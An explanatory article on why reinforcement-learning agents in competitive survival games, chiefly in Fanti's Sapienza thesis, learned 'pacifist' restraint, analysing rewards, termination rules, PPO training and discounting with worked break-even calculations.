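# Why agents trained by reinforcement learning in competitive survival games can learn not to fight

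## Survival games, rewards and how agents learn in them

In a survival game, agents earn reward mainly by staying alive and can usually harm one another. Researchers train these agents with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Survival games appeal to researchers partly because competition can keep producing new skills without anyone designing tasks to teach them. When one agent gets better at fighting, its opponents have to get better too.

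Agents in competitive survival games sometimes stop attacking during training, even though they have a weapon, an opponent within reach and rules meant to set them against each other. The clearest report of this is a 2022 master's thesis from Sapienza University of Rome, *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023). Fanti used the word "pacifist" for agents that held back when an opponent came into range but did not run away. An explanation has to start with the rewards, the rules of the game and the training procedure, because the behaviour came from these and was not programmed in.

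### The learning loop

*Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy's (2025) book-length overview of the field, describes a cycle in which, at each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a reward and a new observation. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the systems discussed below, the policy is a neural network that gives a probability for each available action, so an agent might attack with probability 0.1 and hold still with probability 0.9. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish. Between batches of play, a learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights.

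Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

In Murphy's example, the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, now. By the same formula, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.37 if it is 100 steps away and less than 0.01 if it is 500 steps away. An agent that earned 1 for every step alive and never died would have a discounted return of 100, and about 63 of that would come from the first 100 steps. Murphy notes that the discount factor can also be read as an assumption that the game has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. Fanti also used 0.99, so those agents were trained to give substantial weight to rewards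 within the next hundred steps and very little to rewards a thousand steps away.

### From rewards to behaviour: policy gradients and PPO

Policy-gradient methods change the network by asking, for each action the agent took, whether things afterwards went better or worse than expected. The expectation comes from a second estimate, the value function, which predicts the return from a given situation. The difference between what an action led to and what the value function predicted is the action's advantage. In its simplest form, the update is

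θ ← θ + η Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, η for the size of the adjustment, Aₜ for the advantage, and π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability the policy gave action aₜ in situation sₜ. The adjustment makes actions with a positive advantage more likely in similar situations and those with a negative advantage less likely.

This procedure treats an attack like any other action. The probability of attacking rises or falls depending on what followed earlier attacks, including any retaliation. The update also depends on the actions agents have tried, so a policy that has almost stopped attacking produces almost no new evidence about what attacking would bring.

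Most of the experiments that matter here used one particular policy-gradient method, proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to get more learning out of each batch of play. Collecting experience is expensive, so it is tempting to run many updates on the same batch, but doing this with the plain method often changes the policy so much that it wrecks what the agent had already learned. PPO therefore compares the new probability of each action with the old one. Write ρ for the ratio of the two. For each action, PPO maximizes the smaller of two quantities:

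ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. Suppose an agent attacks with probability 0.10 in some situation and the attack turns out well. Raising that probability on the same batch improves the objective only until it reaches 0.12. If the attack turns out badly, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.08. The agents then play again with the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

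The restriction improved results in tests. Schulman and colleagues tried several versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restriction, although the average was negative only because training went very badly on one task. PPO is old by the standards of the field, but *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as the background to its own method.

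### Learning against copies of oneself

When a game has several agents, the simplest approach is to let each one learn as if it were alone and treat the others as part of the environment. But this environment keeps changing because the others are learning too. An attack that raises an agent's reward against clumsy opponents early in training may stop doing so once they have learned to hit back.

An agent's opponents often come from the same training run. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. For example, a chess program can play both sides of the board with one policy, so its opponent improves exactly as fast as it does.

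In the closely related technique of parameter sharing, all agents in the game use one network with one set of weights. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, credit the technique with much of the field's ability to handle large numbers of agents, since it leaves far fewer weights to train. They also found that indiscriminate sharing can hurt learning in some environments. Agents that share a network can still behave differently, because the network can take an agent's identity as part of its input. In *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026), simulated vehicles share one network, which receives an index identifying the vehicle it is steering. According to *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), such sharing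 amounts to basic self-play when the game is competitive. Fanti's agents shared their weights in this way, and each received its own ID number as input.

Sharing one network does not give agents a common interest or a motive to spare each other. Suppose agent A kills agent B. The algorithm scores A's actions by the rewards A collected afterwards and B's actions by the rewards B collected. If the attack left A better off than expected, attacking becomes more likely in situations like A's. Whatever B did just before dying becomes less likely in situations like B's. Both adjustments change the same weights, but the algorithm never counts B's loss against A's attack. Copies of one network can therefore readily learn to kill each other, and when they stop, the shared weights alone do not explain why.

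In team games, by contrast, the designer may also pool the teammates' rewards. In Fanti's team games, each agent received credit for whatever its team earned.

### What goes into a survival game

A current example is Neural MMO, a research platform modelled on massively multiplayer online games. *Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) describes its standard setting, in which 128 agents on a computer-generated map forage for food and water, fight at close quarters or from a distance, collect equipment and trade. Fanti's game is much smaller, a walled room seen from above in which the agents are discs, but it shares most of its basic parts with Neural MMO.

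**Health and supplies.** An agent dies when its health reaches zero. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition version of Neural MMO in which agents started with 100 points each of health, food and water. Fanti's agents did not need to eat, but they could pick up healing items.

**Attack range.** Fanti's agents carried a short weapon, and a blow landed only if the weapon touched its target. An agent can fight only when an opponent is within reach, so a count of attacks means little without a count of how often this was the case.

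Many survival games borrow a shrinking safe zone from battle-royale video games. Agents outside the zone take steady damage. In Liu and colleagues' competition, the zone began to close at step 240 and lost one tile every 16 steps. Fanti's zone shrank to nothing, so no agent could live forever. A shrinking zone pushes agents together and can leave them competing for space, but it does not by itself reward violence.

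A survival game can be a free-for-all, where every agent is on its own, or a team game, where some of the other agents are allies. Liu and colleagues divided their 128 agents into 16 teams. Fanti ran both kinds of game and made it impossible to attack a teammate.

**Rewards.** The main reward is usually a small amount for each step the agent stays alive. The designer can add a one-off reward for killing an opponent (a kill reward) and a one-off penalty for dying (a death penalty), or a penalty for each step spent dead.

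The **termination rule** is the condition that ends an episode. Fanti used two such rules. Under the first, the game stopped when every agent was dead. Under the second, it stopped as soon as no more than one agent or team was left, so killing the last opponent also stopped the winner from earning more reward for staying alive.

Small changes to these parts can alter how willing agents are to fight. Liu and colleagues trained three kinds of built-in opponent for their competition and named them "reckless", "ruthless" and "coward". They made the cowards by training reckless agents further with added penalties, after which the agents never struck first at a more capable rival.

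Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025) report the latest competition results in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent had its own task, such as reaching a place, acquiring an item or defeating other agents. In the final, where the best entries shared one world, the top entry completed 25.2% of its tasks and the organizers' PPO baseline completed 6.4%. The score counted tasks, but survival still mattered a great deal. In the preliminary round, an entry's rank by average lifespan correlated at 0.91 with its rank by tasks completed. One of the two winning teams rewarded its agents for inflicting damage. The other tried discouraging damage to other players, so that agents would live longer, and saw no significant improvement.

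Choe and colleagues note that many agents die near the start of a game. Hunger and computer-controlled enemies can also kill agents, so these deaths do not measure how much the agents fought one another, but they are a reminder that survival games do not always become peaceful. Agents may also be peaceful for reasons other than learning. *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used Neural MMO with combat switched off, so its agents could not fight each other.

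### Who gains from a fight

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's equal loss, as in a duel that gives the winner 1 and the loser −1. In a general-sum game, rewards don't have to balance this way, so both sides can gain or lose together. If two agents each earn 1 for every step they stay alive, a step without fighting benefits both, even though each could kill the other. A game can therefore be competitive and include weapons without being zero-sum. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) describes Neural MMO as general-sum, even though its agents compete over resources.

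A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. It need not be a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, as Murphy sets it out, two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and three years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so mutual confession is the only equilibrium, even though both prisoners would prefer mutual silence. Other games have several equilibria, some much better for the players than others.

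Murphy writes that training by self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden from the players, but in general-sum games it can cycle between strategies without reaching one. So if agents have stopped fighting by the end of a training run, that does not prove that peace is an equilibrium, because the run may have ended before their behaviour changed again.

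### Ways of not fighting

"Pacifist" describes what an observer sees, and several different behaviours can look pacifist. Restraint means neither attacking an opponent within reach nor moving away from it. Active avoidance means staying out of an opponent's reach by fleeing, spreading out or giving way. Cooperation is behaviour that benefits another agent and persists because the cooperating agent gains something in return.

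All of these cases produce few kills, and so do agents that attack constantly but steer too badly to hit anyone. Telling them apart requires changing the opponent or the situation and checking whether the agents stay peaceful.

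## The experiment that produced "pacifist" agents

Fanti built the survival game to see what skills agents would learn through competition. It was modeled on an OpenAI experiment in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated three-dimensional world. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy between the two sides. Hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, seekers learned to get in by using ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. Neither side was rewarded for touching a box or a ramp. Fanti wanted a simpler and faster world, with rules from survival video games, in which the same kind of escalation might happen. The agents learned to survive, but their strategies did not escalate in this way.

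Fanti's CV dates the master's degree to 24 October 2022. The paper drawn from the thesis followed in January 2023.

### The room, the weapon and the zone

Agents move around the walled room under simulated physics, so they carry momentum and can overshoot. They can push themselves forwards, backwards or sideways, and they can turn. At every step an agent also chooses whether to attack, whether to use the last item it picked up, and whether to give that item away. Each of the three movement controls has three settings and each of the other choices has two, which makes 216 possible combinations per step.

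The weapon is a fixed-length line that points the way the agent faces. Agents lose no reward for attacking empty space. They see anything in a cone in front of them unless something blocks the view, and they observe the position, speed and health of any agent they see. Fanti points out that an opponent within reach of the weapon is always inside the cone, so an agent that leaves such an opponent alone has not just failed to notice it.

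Some versions of the game contain only healing items, which add to an agent's health with no upper limit. Others also contain rectangular boxes of random size. Agents can break a box with the weapon, pick up the item it leaves behind, and use that item to place the box somewhere else. A dying agent drops everything it carries, so its killer can in principle collect some of those items.

The safe zone is a circle that alternates between standing still and shrinking while it moves to a new random location. Agents observe both the current circle and the next one. After the last phase, agents can delay death only by finding more healing items. Fanti gives no figures for starting health, damage per blow or episode length, but says that a blow does much more damage than the zone.

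### Three levels of competitiveness

At each step, an agent or team receives the reward

R = a·r_alive + (1 − a)·r_dead + k·r_kill + d·r_death

Here a is 1 if the agent is alive and 0 if it is dead, k is the number of opponents it killed in that step, and d is 1 only in the step when it dies. The designer sets the other four numbers. Fanti used three combinations and called them low, medium and high competitiveness.

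| Level | Each step alive | Each step dead | Each kill | Dying | Episode ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all agents are dead |
| Medium | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | at most one agent or team is alive |
| High | +1 | −1 | +100 | −100 | at most one agent or team is alive |

Fanti expected the levels to differ in how much they encouraged violence. Under the low rules, attacking brings no significant advantage as long as the safe zone is big enough, and the best strategy is to live as long as possible. When kills earn a positive reward and the episode ends with one survivor, killing should bring a considerable advantage. But Fanti noted that, depending on the size of the kill reward, an agent might do better to survive as long as it could and fight only late in the game.

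The medium level's penalty for being dead is milder than it looks. It accrues at each step, but a two-agent episode ends as soon as one agent dies, so the penalty has no time to build up and the winner ends up barely better off than the loser. Fanti notes that the two agents' returns differed by only 1, which made their curves indistinguishable on the plots. The same was true of the two teams in the medium team games.

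### Training

Fanti trained the agents using PPO with shared networks and a discount factor of 0.99. They trained for 10 million steps in each variant of the game, with 16,384 steps in each batch of experience. If the batch size is measured in game steps, the agents went through about 610 rounds of play and adjustment per variant.

The software also stopped updating on a batch early if the new policy had moved too far from the old one. Fanti calculated this distance using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In early experiments without early stopping, updates either ruined the policy or made learning much slower. The agents' behaviour was evidently sensitive to the details of the training procedure, but Fanti does not say whether those details also affected their willingness to fight.

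Fanti's agents could not see hidden objects during training. Baker and colleagues had given their value function a full view of the game while training, though each agent acted only on what it could see. Fanti tried training with full information but dropped it because the resulting agents were slightly less inclined to explore in search of healing items.

During training, Fanti recorded the rewards and the numbers of healing items used, boxes placed and kills in each episode. Descriptions of how agents behaved when they met come from watching the trained agents play.

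### Two agents, each on its own

Fanti trained eight variants, four of them free-for-alls between two agents and four of them games between two teams of two.

| Variant | Level | Items | Kills per episode | What the trained agents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all 1 | Low | Healing | Below 1, but the most of the four | Attacked opponents in range without seeking them out |
| Free-for-all 2 | Medium | Healing | Fell almost to zero | Attacked empty space, almost stopped when an opponent was in range |
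| Free-for-all 3 | Medium | Healing, boxes | Close to zero, rising very slowly | Attacked only when a box was in range |
| Free-for-all 4 | High | Healing, boxes | Close to zero, rising slowly | Varied widely from one episode to the next |
| Teams 1 | Low | Healing, boxes | Close to zero, with a peak at about 3 million steps | Spread out, attacked opponents in range |
| Teams 2 | Medium | Healing | Highest from 2 to 4 million steps, then a slow fall | Spread out, attacked opponents in range |
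| Teams 3 | Medium | Healing, boxes | Close to zero, no clear trend | Spread out, attacked opponents in range |
| Teams 4 | High | Healing, boxes | Slow rise to roughly the level of Teams 1 | Attacked opponents in range, wandered out of the zone |

In all four free-for-alls, the agents learned to follow the safe zone and collect healing items they could see. Where episodes lasted until the zone disappeared, they also learned to rush around looking for healing items to live a little longer. Rewards were still rising when training ended, so the agents had not finished learning.

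Surprisingly, the least competitive rules produced the most killing. In the low-competitiveness game, kills rose early in training and then settled at a noisy level below one per episode. With two agents, an episode could normally have at most one kill. The agents did not hunt each other, but if one found its opponent within range, it almost always attacked. In the medium-competitiveness game, which had the same items, kills nearly vanished by the end of training.

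These two games had the same number of agents and the same objects, so the likely explanations are the rewards and the termination rule. Fanti changed both at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Still, one difference bears directly on killing. Under the low rules, a survivor keeps earning +1 per step after its opponent dies, but under the medium rules it does not.

The "pacifist" agents were those in the two medium-competitiveness free-for-alls, and they held back in different ways in each. In the game with only healing items, the agents attacked almost continuously when nobody was in range but nearly stopped when an opponent came within reach. This is good evidence of learned restraint, because the agents could clearly still use the weapon, and a general decline in attacking would also have reduced attacks on empty space. Those attacks brought neither gain nor loss, so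 there was little reason for training to remove them, whereas attacks on an opponent had consequences.

With boxes in the room, the agents attacked only when a box was in range. They broke boxes but hardly ever placed one, so they were apparently not building anything. This is a slightly weaker example of peaceful behavior, because kills rose very slowly during training, although they stayed near zero. Longer training might have produced more fighting, or the rise might have been noise.

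Fanti makes clear that the pacifist agents did not run away from each other, though the phrase "actively avoid combat interaction" in the same discussion could suggest that they did.

Even when agents gained 100 points for a kill and lost 100 for a death, kills in the high-competitiveness free-for-all rose slowly and remained close to zero. Fanti mostly saw three kinds of episode. In some, one agent killed the other early, and rewards were poor. In others, the agents never interacted and survived until the closing zone forced them out, which brought high rewards. In the third kind, agents died because they failed to follow the safe zone properly.

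These agents were less competent than those in the other free-for-alls. They often moved around outside the zone or missed healing items in plain view, and they used far fewer healing items. Some of their episodes were peaceful, but the low number of kills is not good evidence of restraint, because an agent that dies outside the zone has had less time to meet other agents. Fanti did not count this variant as pacifist.

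### Two against two

Agents showed no such restraint in the team games. In all four variants, they almost always attacked when an opponent came into range, but kills stayed well below one per episode. They did not seek out opponents, and in most of these games they ended up far apart.

In the team games with boxes, kills were again clearly more common in the low-competitiveness version than in the medium one. This was the same surprising order as in the free-for-alls, this time with more agents and separate training runs. The absolute numbers were small in both cases, and Fanti reports them as curves without a statistical test. In the high-competitiveness team game, kills were about as common as in the low one.

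Performance in the first three team games rose until about 4 million steps and then fell for both teams. Fanti therefore watched two versions of each policy, one saved at about 4 million steps and one from the end of training. The earlier agents followed the safe zone much more consistently and tended to gather near its centre, though Fanti could not tell whether they did so on purpose. The later agents often scattered to different corners of the map, and in many episodes one agent on each team stood outside the zone and died fairly early, while its teammate lived on.

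Fanti thought the agents had learned that standing near others was dangerous. Opponents in these games attacked at close range, and a blow did much more damage than being outside the zone, so in the short term it made sense to keep away from other agents even if that meant leaving the zone. Fanti also considered catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning something new, but thought it unlikely after watching the agents.

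The kill counts fit this account fairly well in the low-competitiveness game and the medium one without boxes, where kills peaked before returns did and then fell, as they would if agents were learning to keep their distance. In the medium game with boxes, kills showed no clear trend. Fanti did not run the late policies in a room without opponents. If the agents had gone back to following the zone there, fear of attack would be a much better explanation than forgetting, whereas continued wandering would make forgetting more likely.

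Agents learned to spare opponents in two free-for-alls but in none of the team games. Fanti suggests that this could be due to chance or to shared rewards. A team kept earning its reward as long as one member was alive, so the first death on a team did not directly reduce that reward, which left more room for careless behaviour. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, Baker and colleagues gave every hider −1 if a seeker could see any one of them, so a single badly hidden agent lowered the whole team's reward. Fanti did not test the shared-reward explanation by changing the team reward.

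Fanti thought that agents that spread out would probably not develop new ways of interacting with further training, because they had already learned to stay apart. The pacifist agents were still close enough to fight, and Fanti thought they might start fighting again if they trained more on the last phases of an episode, when the safe zone becomes too small to share.

### Fanti's four design flaws

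Fanti blamed several of these results on the design of the game and listed four flaws.

The first concerns healing items. Because health had no maximum, an item was worth as much to a healthy agent as to one close to death. Agents used every item as soon as they picked it up, and never saved one or gave one to a teammate. This also removed a possible reason to kill, since opponents had no items to drop. Fanti suggested adding a maximum health value, which would make it worthwhile to carry items and perhaps to kill for them.

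The second flaw was the team reward, which allowed teammates to be careless. A surviving partner was useful mainly for fighting together or exchanging healing items, but agents rarely fought and never exchanged anything. Fanti proposed changing the reward or adding mechanics that make teammates more valuable to each other.

The third flaw Fanti identifies is the most important for explaining the peace. The kill reward and death penalty failed to produce much combat, and the high-competitiveness games resembled the medium ones. Fanti attributes this to both kinds of game ending when only one agent or team remained. Agents did better to avoid combat early in the episode, because fighting then risked giving up a long stretch of +1 rewards that could add up to much more than the 100 points for a kill.

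This explanation fits the peaceful, high-scoring episodes in the fourth free-for-all and Fanti's earlier remark that agents might prefer to postpone a fight. But it comes from reasoning about the rewards, not from a separate experiment, and with a discount factor of 0.99 it is not obvious that distant survival rewards outweigh an immediate 100 points for a kill. Fanti suggested either raising the kill reward or dropping it and relying on indirect competition for the safe zone. Trying several kill rewards under the same termination rule would have tested the explanation directly, as would keeping the reward at 100 and letting the survivor play on.

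The fourth flaw was the movement system. Agents had to steer by applying forces, and they sometimes drifted out of the zone or shot past a healing item. Fanti mentions this as a reason for inconsistent performance in general. It probably also affected fighting, because the weapon had a short reach. Poor steering cannot explain why some agents attacked empty space and then stopped in front of an opponent, but it could have reduced kills in the other games.

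### Limits of the study

The free-for-alls had two agents and the team games had four. With two agents, killing the opponent leaves the killer alone, and under the medium and high rules it also ends the game. In a larger free-for-all, an agent could kill one opponent and keep playing against the rest. The restraint Fanti saw may therefore be specific to duels, but Fanti did not test larger free-for-alls.

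Training was also much shorter than in the work that inspired the experiment. Baker and colleagues needed 31.7 billion frames before hiders learned to lock the ramps away, about 3,200 times Fanti's 10 million steps. The comparison is rough, because hide-and-seek is a more complicated game and much of that time went into learning to use tools. It is still relevant because behaviour in hide-and-seek kept changing as training continued. Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defence to be the last stage, but two more strategies appeared after it. Fanti recognized the difference in scale and recommended training fewer variants for longer.

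Fanti also does not mention repeating any of the runs. Researchers usually train the same system several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of a run, because results can vary a great deal. Baker and colleagues plotted three runs. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) used ten seeds and 500 million steps per run for a set of simulated robot tasks, and also measured the margin of error with fewer seeds. With two seeds, the margin of error on the final scores was about 90% of the average score, compared with 40% for three seeds and 22% for five. On two of the tasks, three runs happened to agree closely, but the next 17 contradicted them.

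Those are single-agent tasks, so the percentages do not carry over to Fanti's game, but they show how little one run per variant can establish. The finding that low competitiveness produced more kills than medium is somewhat better supported, since it appeared in both the free-for-alls and the team games. Restraint appeared in both medium free-for-alls but in neither medium team game. Repeating the experiment could well produce a different mix of outcomes.

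Much of the evidence about behaviour also comes from Fanti's own observations. Fanti watched each policy over multiple episodes but doesn't report how often opponents came within range or how often agents attacked when they did. The kill curves confirm that few agents were killed with the weapon, but Fanti's description is the only evidence of whether this was because agents held back, missed or never met.

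Fanti does not report testing the agents against outside opponents. The agents shared a network and learned together, so a pacifist agent met only opponents with the same policy. Seeing whether it fought back against an aggressive outsider or stood there and died would help us understand a good deal about what it had learned. Fanti also did not train agents with separate networks. Baker and colleagues did this in hide-and-seek and saw all six stages, though learning took more experience, so sharing a network was not responsible for the strategies in that game.

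### What has followed since

The study appears to have had no replication or direct follow-up as of December 2026. Andrea Fanti's staff page at Sapienza University of Rome, which lists publications up to 2025, includes later work on trust between agents, transfer learning and air-quality forecasting, but nothing further on the survival game.

The closest recent parallels are remarks by designers of other combat games. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) describes a battle simulator in which a team of learning agents fights opponents that follow hand-written rules. The team earns rewards for gaining an advantage in health, and gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Lee and colleagues report that the penalty for losing often makes agents too cautious to fight. To discourage this, the learning team loses if time runs out with both sides equally healthy. Lee and colleagues do not compare results with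 and without this rule, so it is unclear how much it helps.

*TABX* supports the general point that agents may avoid a fight when losing is heavily penalized. It does not explain Fanti's pacifist agents, which held back from fighting in games with no separate penalty for dying. Fanti added the 100-point penalty only in the high-competitiveness games.

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) describes how designers trained a squad of computer-controlled characters to fight an evasive bot. The characters earned a reward for staying close to the bot, but a separate reward for retreating was originally large enough to cancel it out. Both sides backed away from each other, and some episodes contained no combat. The designers then halved the reward coefficients. They also had to add a ranged attack, because characters with only a close-range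 weapon could not get near enough to the bot to do effective damage.

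## What a kill is worth under different rewards and end-of-game rules

An agent that starts a fight gives up the reward it would have earned by leaving its opponent alone. Whether fighting is worthwhile depends on the odds of winning and on what each side earns afterwards, so the rule for ending the game matters as much as any reward for killing.

### The attack inequality

Attacking pays when

p(K + V_alone) + (1 − p)(D + V_dead) > V_peace

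Here p is the attacker's chance of winning the fight, K is the kill reward, and D is the death penalty, a negative number. V_alone is the winner's expected return after the kill, V_dead is the loser's expected return after dying, and V_peace is the attacker's expected return if the two agents carry on without fighting. All three are discounted, because agents are trained to increase their discounted return. The break-even chance is the value of p at which fighting and not fighting have the same expected return for the attacker.

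This assumes that an attack leads straight to a fight in which one agent dies, whereas real attacks can miss and opponents can run away. It also takes p as given, although an attacker's chances depend a good deal on whether its opponent hits back.

### Fanti's three reward levels

Under Fanti's low-competitiveness rules, there is no kill reward or death penalty, and the game continues until everyone is dead. An agent receives +1 per step whether or not it has killed its opponent. If the opponent doesn't affect how long the agent lives, V_alone equals V_peace, so even a certain kill gains nothing, and an attack that risks the agent's own death lowers its expected return.

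Killing can still be worthwhile if it lets the killer live longer, for example by leaving it more healing items. Suppose an agent would live for another 100 steps beside its opponent or 120 steps alone. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 63.4 and 70.1, so the agent would need a better than 90% chance of winning for a fight to be worthwhile. If it would live for 500 steps beside its opponent or 600 alone, it would need a chance of more than 99.5%, because discounting makes the extra steps almost worthless.

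The low rules therefore give agents little direct reason to attack, yet these agents attacked almost every time an opponent came within range. The inequality explains why training did not strongly discourage killing, but it explains the agents' aggression less well, unless their opponents were dangerous enough to make waiting a bad option.

Under the medium rules, a kill in a two-agent game also stops the winner from collecting further reward. If the agents could have lived in peace for another 100 steps, even a kill that was certain to succeed would lose the killer about 63 discounted points and gain it almost nothing.

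Each agent benefits from keeping its opponent alive, because it stops earning reward when either of them dies. This is odd for rules that were meant to be more competitive, but it fits the near disappearance of kills in Fanti's medium free-for-alls. It also casts doubt on Fanti's suggestion that these agents might fight over the last of the safe zone if they trained more on the end of the game. With only two agents, a kill ends the game, so it can't give the winner more time in the zone, though it could in a larger free-for-all where the game would continue.

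The high rules add a reward of 100 for a kill and −100 for dying, but the game still ends when one agent is left. A guaranteed kill is therefore worth 100. This is also the most that survival could be worth, since +1 per step forever, with a discount factor of 0.99, has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100.

### Why fights should return near the end

Real episodes end, and the value of peace falls as the end approaches. We can calculate by how much with a simple model. Fanti did not make this calculation and gives no episode lengths, so the numbers of steps below are hypothetical.

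Suppose two agents in the high-competitiveness game have T peaceful steps left before the closing zone kills one of them. Each is equally likely to die first, and the survivor gets no kill reward because the zone did the killing. If they leave each other alone, each can expect

V_peace = 100(1 − 0.99^T) − 50 × 0.99^T = 100 − 150 × 0.99^T

The first term is the income from T steps alive, and the second is a one-in-two chance of the death penalty, discounted by T steps. If one agent attacks now and the fight is instant, it can expect 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. Attacking is better when

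p > 1 − 0.75 × 0.99^T

The table compares this with the result for undiscounted totals, where the condition becomes p > 0.25 + T/200.

| Peaceful steps left (T) | Discounted value of peace | Break-even chance with γ = 0.99 | Break-even chance without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.0 | 0.995 | None: peace beats a certain kill |
| 200 | 79.9 | 0.90 | None: peace beats a certain kill |
| 100 | 45.1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
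| 40 | −0.3 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 20 | −22.7 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

With 500 steps left, an agent should attack only if it is almost certain to win. Evenly matched agents should start fighting when about 40 steps remain. With 20 steps left, even an agent that expects to lose most fights should attack, because it already faces a 50% chance of a death penalty and has little income left to protect.

The table also qualifies Fanti's explanation for the lack of combat, which was that survival could bring a much higher reward than a kill. This is true of undiscounted totals, where 500 steps alive earn 500 points. But the agents trained on discounted returns, in which survival is never worth more than 100. A guaranteed kill would be worth 100, slightly more than the 99 for 500 peaceful steps. Peace is worth more once there is a risk of losing, since an attack with a 90% chance of winning is worth only 80.

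The discount factor therefore helps determine what a kill is worth, even though designers usually choose it for other reasons. Fanti did not vary it, but at 0.999 endless survival would have been worth 1,000, and the original explanation would easily have held. At 0.95 endless survival would have been worth only 20, and an agent far from the end of the game should have attacked whenever its chance of winning was above 60%.

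Fanti's observations do not confirm the predicted late fights. In the peaceful episodes of the high-competitiveness free-for-all, the agents never interacted before the zone forced them out. This may be because they were out of each other's reach at the end, or because they had not trained long enough. They were also less competent than the other free-for-all agents, so they are a poor test of the model.

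*Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) provides some evidence of an end-of-game effect in a combat simulation on a hexagonal grid. The reward for gaining points shrinks as the agent's side loses strength, so early losses make later gains less valuable. On the last turn, there are no later gains to protect. The designers added a terminal bonus of 25 points and report that it discourages units from moving into enemy range on that turn.

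Another example is OpenAI Five, a system that learned Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five characters, and beat the reigning world champions in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a small experiment in which the designers removed all the intermediate rewards and left only the one for winning or losing. The agents still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently. They seemed less effective early in the game, but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. The designers also lengthened the agents' time horizon from 180 seconds to an hour, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of either change.

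The full version of OpenAI Five scaled rewards down over time, which made late fighting less rewarding. Heroes become much more powerful during a game, so the last stages produce more reward than the first. To stop training from concentrating on those stages, the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After half an hour, a reward for gold or damage was worth about a fifth of its original value.

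### Changing the price of killing and dying

Fanti suggested raising the kill reward, and the inequality gives a rough estimate of how much. With the death penalty still at 100 and the end of the game far off, evenly matched agents would need a kill reward of about 300 before attacking was worthwhile. An agent with a 90% chance of winning would need about 122.

Letting the survivor play on would also make fighting more worthwhile, because the winner would keep receiving its reward each step while the loser kept receiving −1. Far from the end of the game, the break-even chance of winning a fight would drop from nearly 1 to 0.75 without any change to the kill reward.

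Other designers have made killing much more attractive than Fanti did. In the battle game of *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020), four groups of agents earn between 80 and 100 for a kill, depending on the victim's group, and lose only 1 for dying. They earn nothing for staying alive and lose 0.01 for each move. Ignoring any later kills that a dead agent misses, a fight for an 80-point reward breaks even if the agent has a 1 in 81 chance of winning. Fanti's kill reward was just as large, but agents lost an equal amount for dying and kept earning rewards while they stayed alive.

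*Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) offers the clearest before-and-after comparison. It simulates artificial animals that belong to tribes and collect bricks. At first, an animal gained only indirectly from winning a fight. The loser dropped any brick it was carrying and could not act for 5, 20 or 50 seconds, depending on the version. Fights were comparatively rare because most animals did better by fetching bricks than by risking a loss. The author then added a reward of 1 for winning and a penalty of 1 for losing, and combat increased, as intended. This was an informal test rather than a careful ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system and keeps the rest fixed. Still, it supports the idea that agents with a safe way to earn reward may not fight unless they are rewarded directly for it.

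The listed reward for a kill can understate what the kill is worth if agents also gain from it in other ways. OpenAI Five's agents received −0.6 for killing an enemy hero, but the kill also brought gold and experience, which earned them 0.006 per unit of gold and 0.002 per point of experience. Either 100 units of gold or 300 points of experience was enough to cancel the −0.6. The designers made the listed reward negative because they thought the total reward for a kill would otherwise be too high. A hero lost 1 for dying, and every member of the team received 5 for winning the game.

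Sharing rewards among teammates also changes the cost of dying. OpenAI Five used a setting called team spirit, written τ, to blend a hero's own reward with its team's average:

final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

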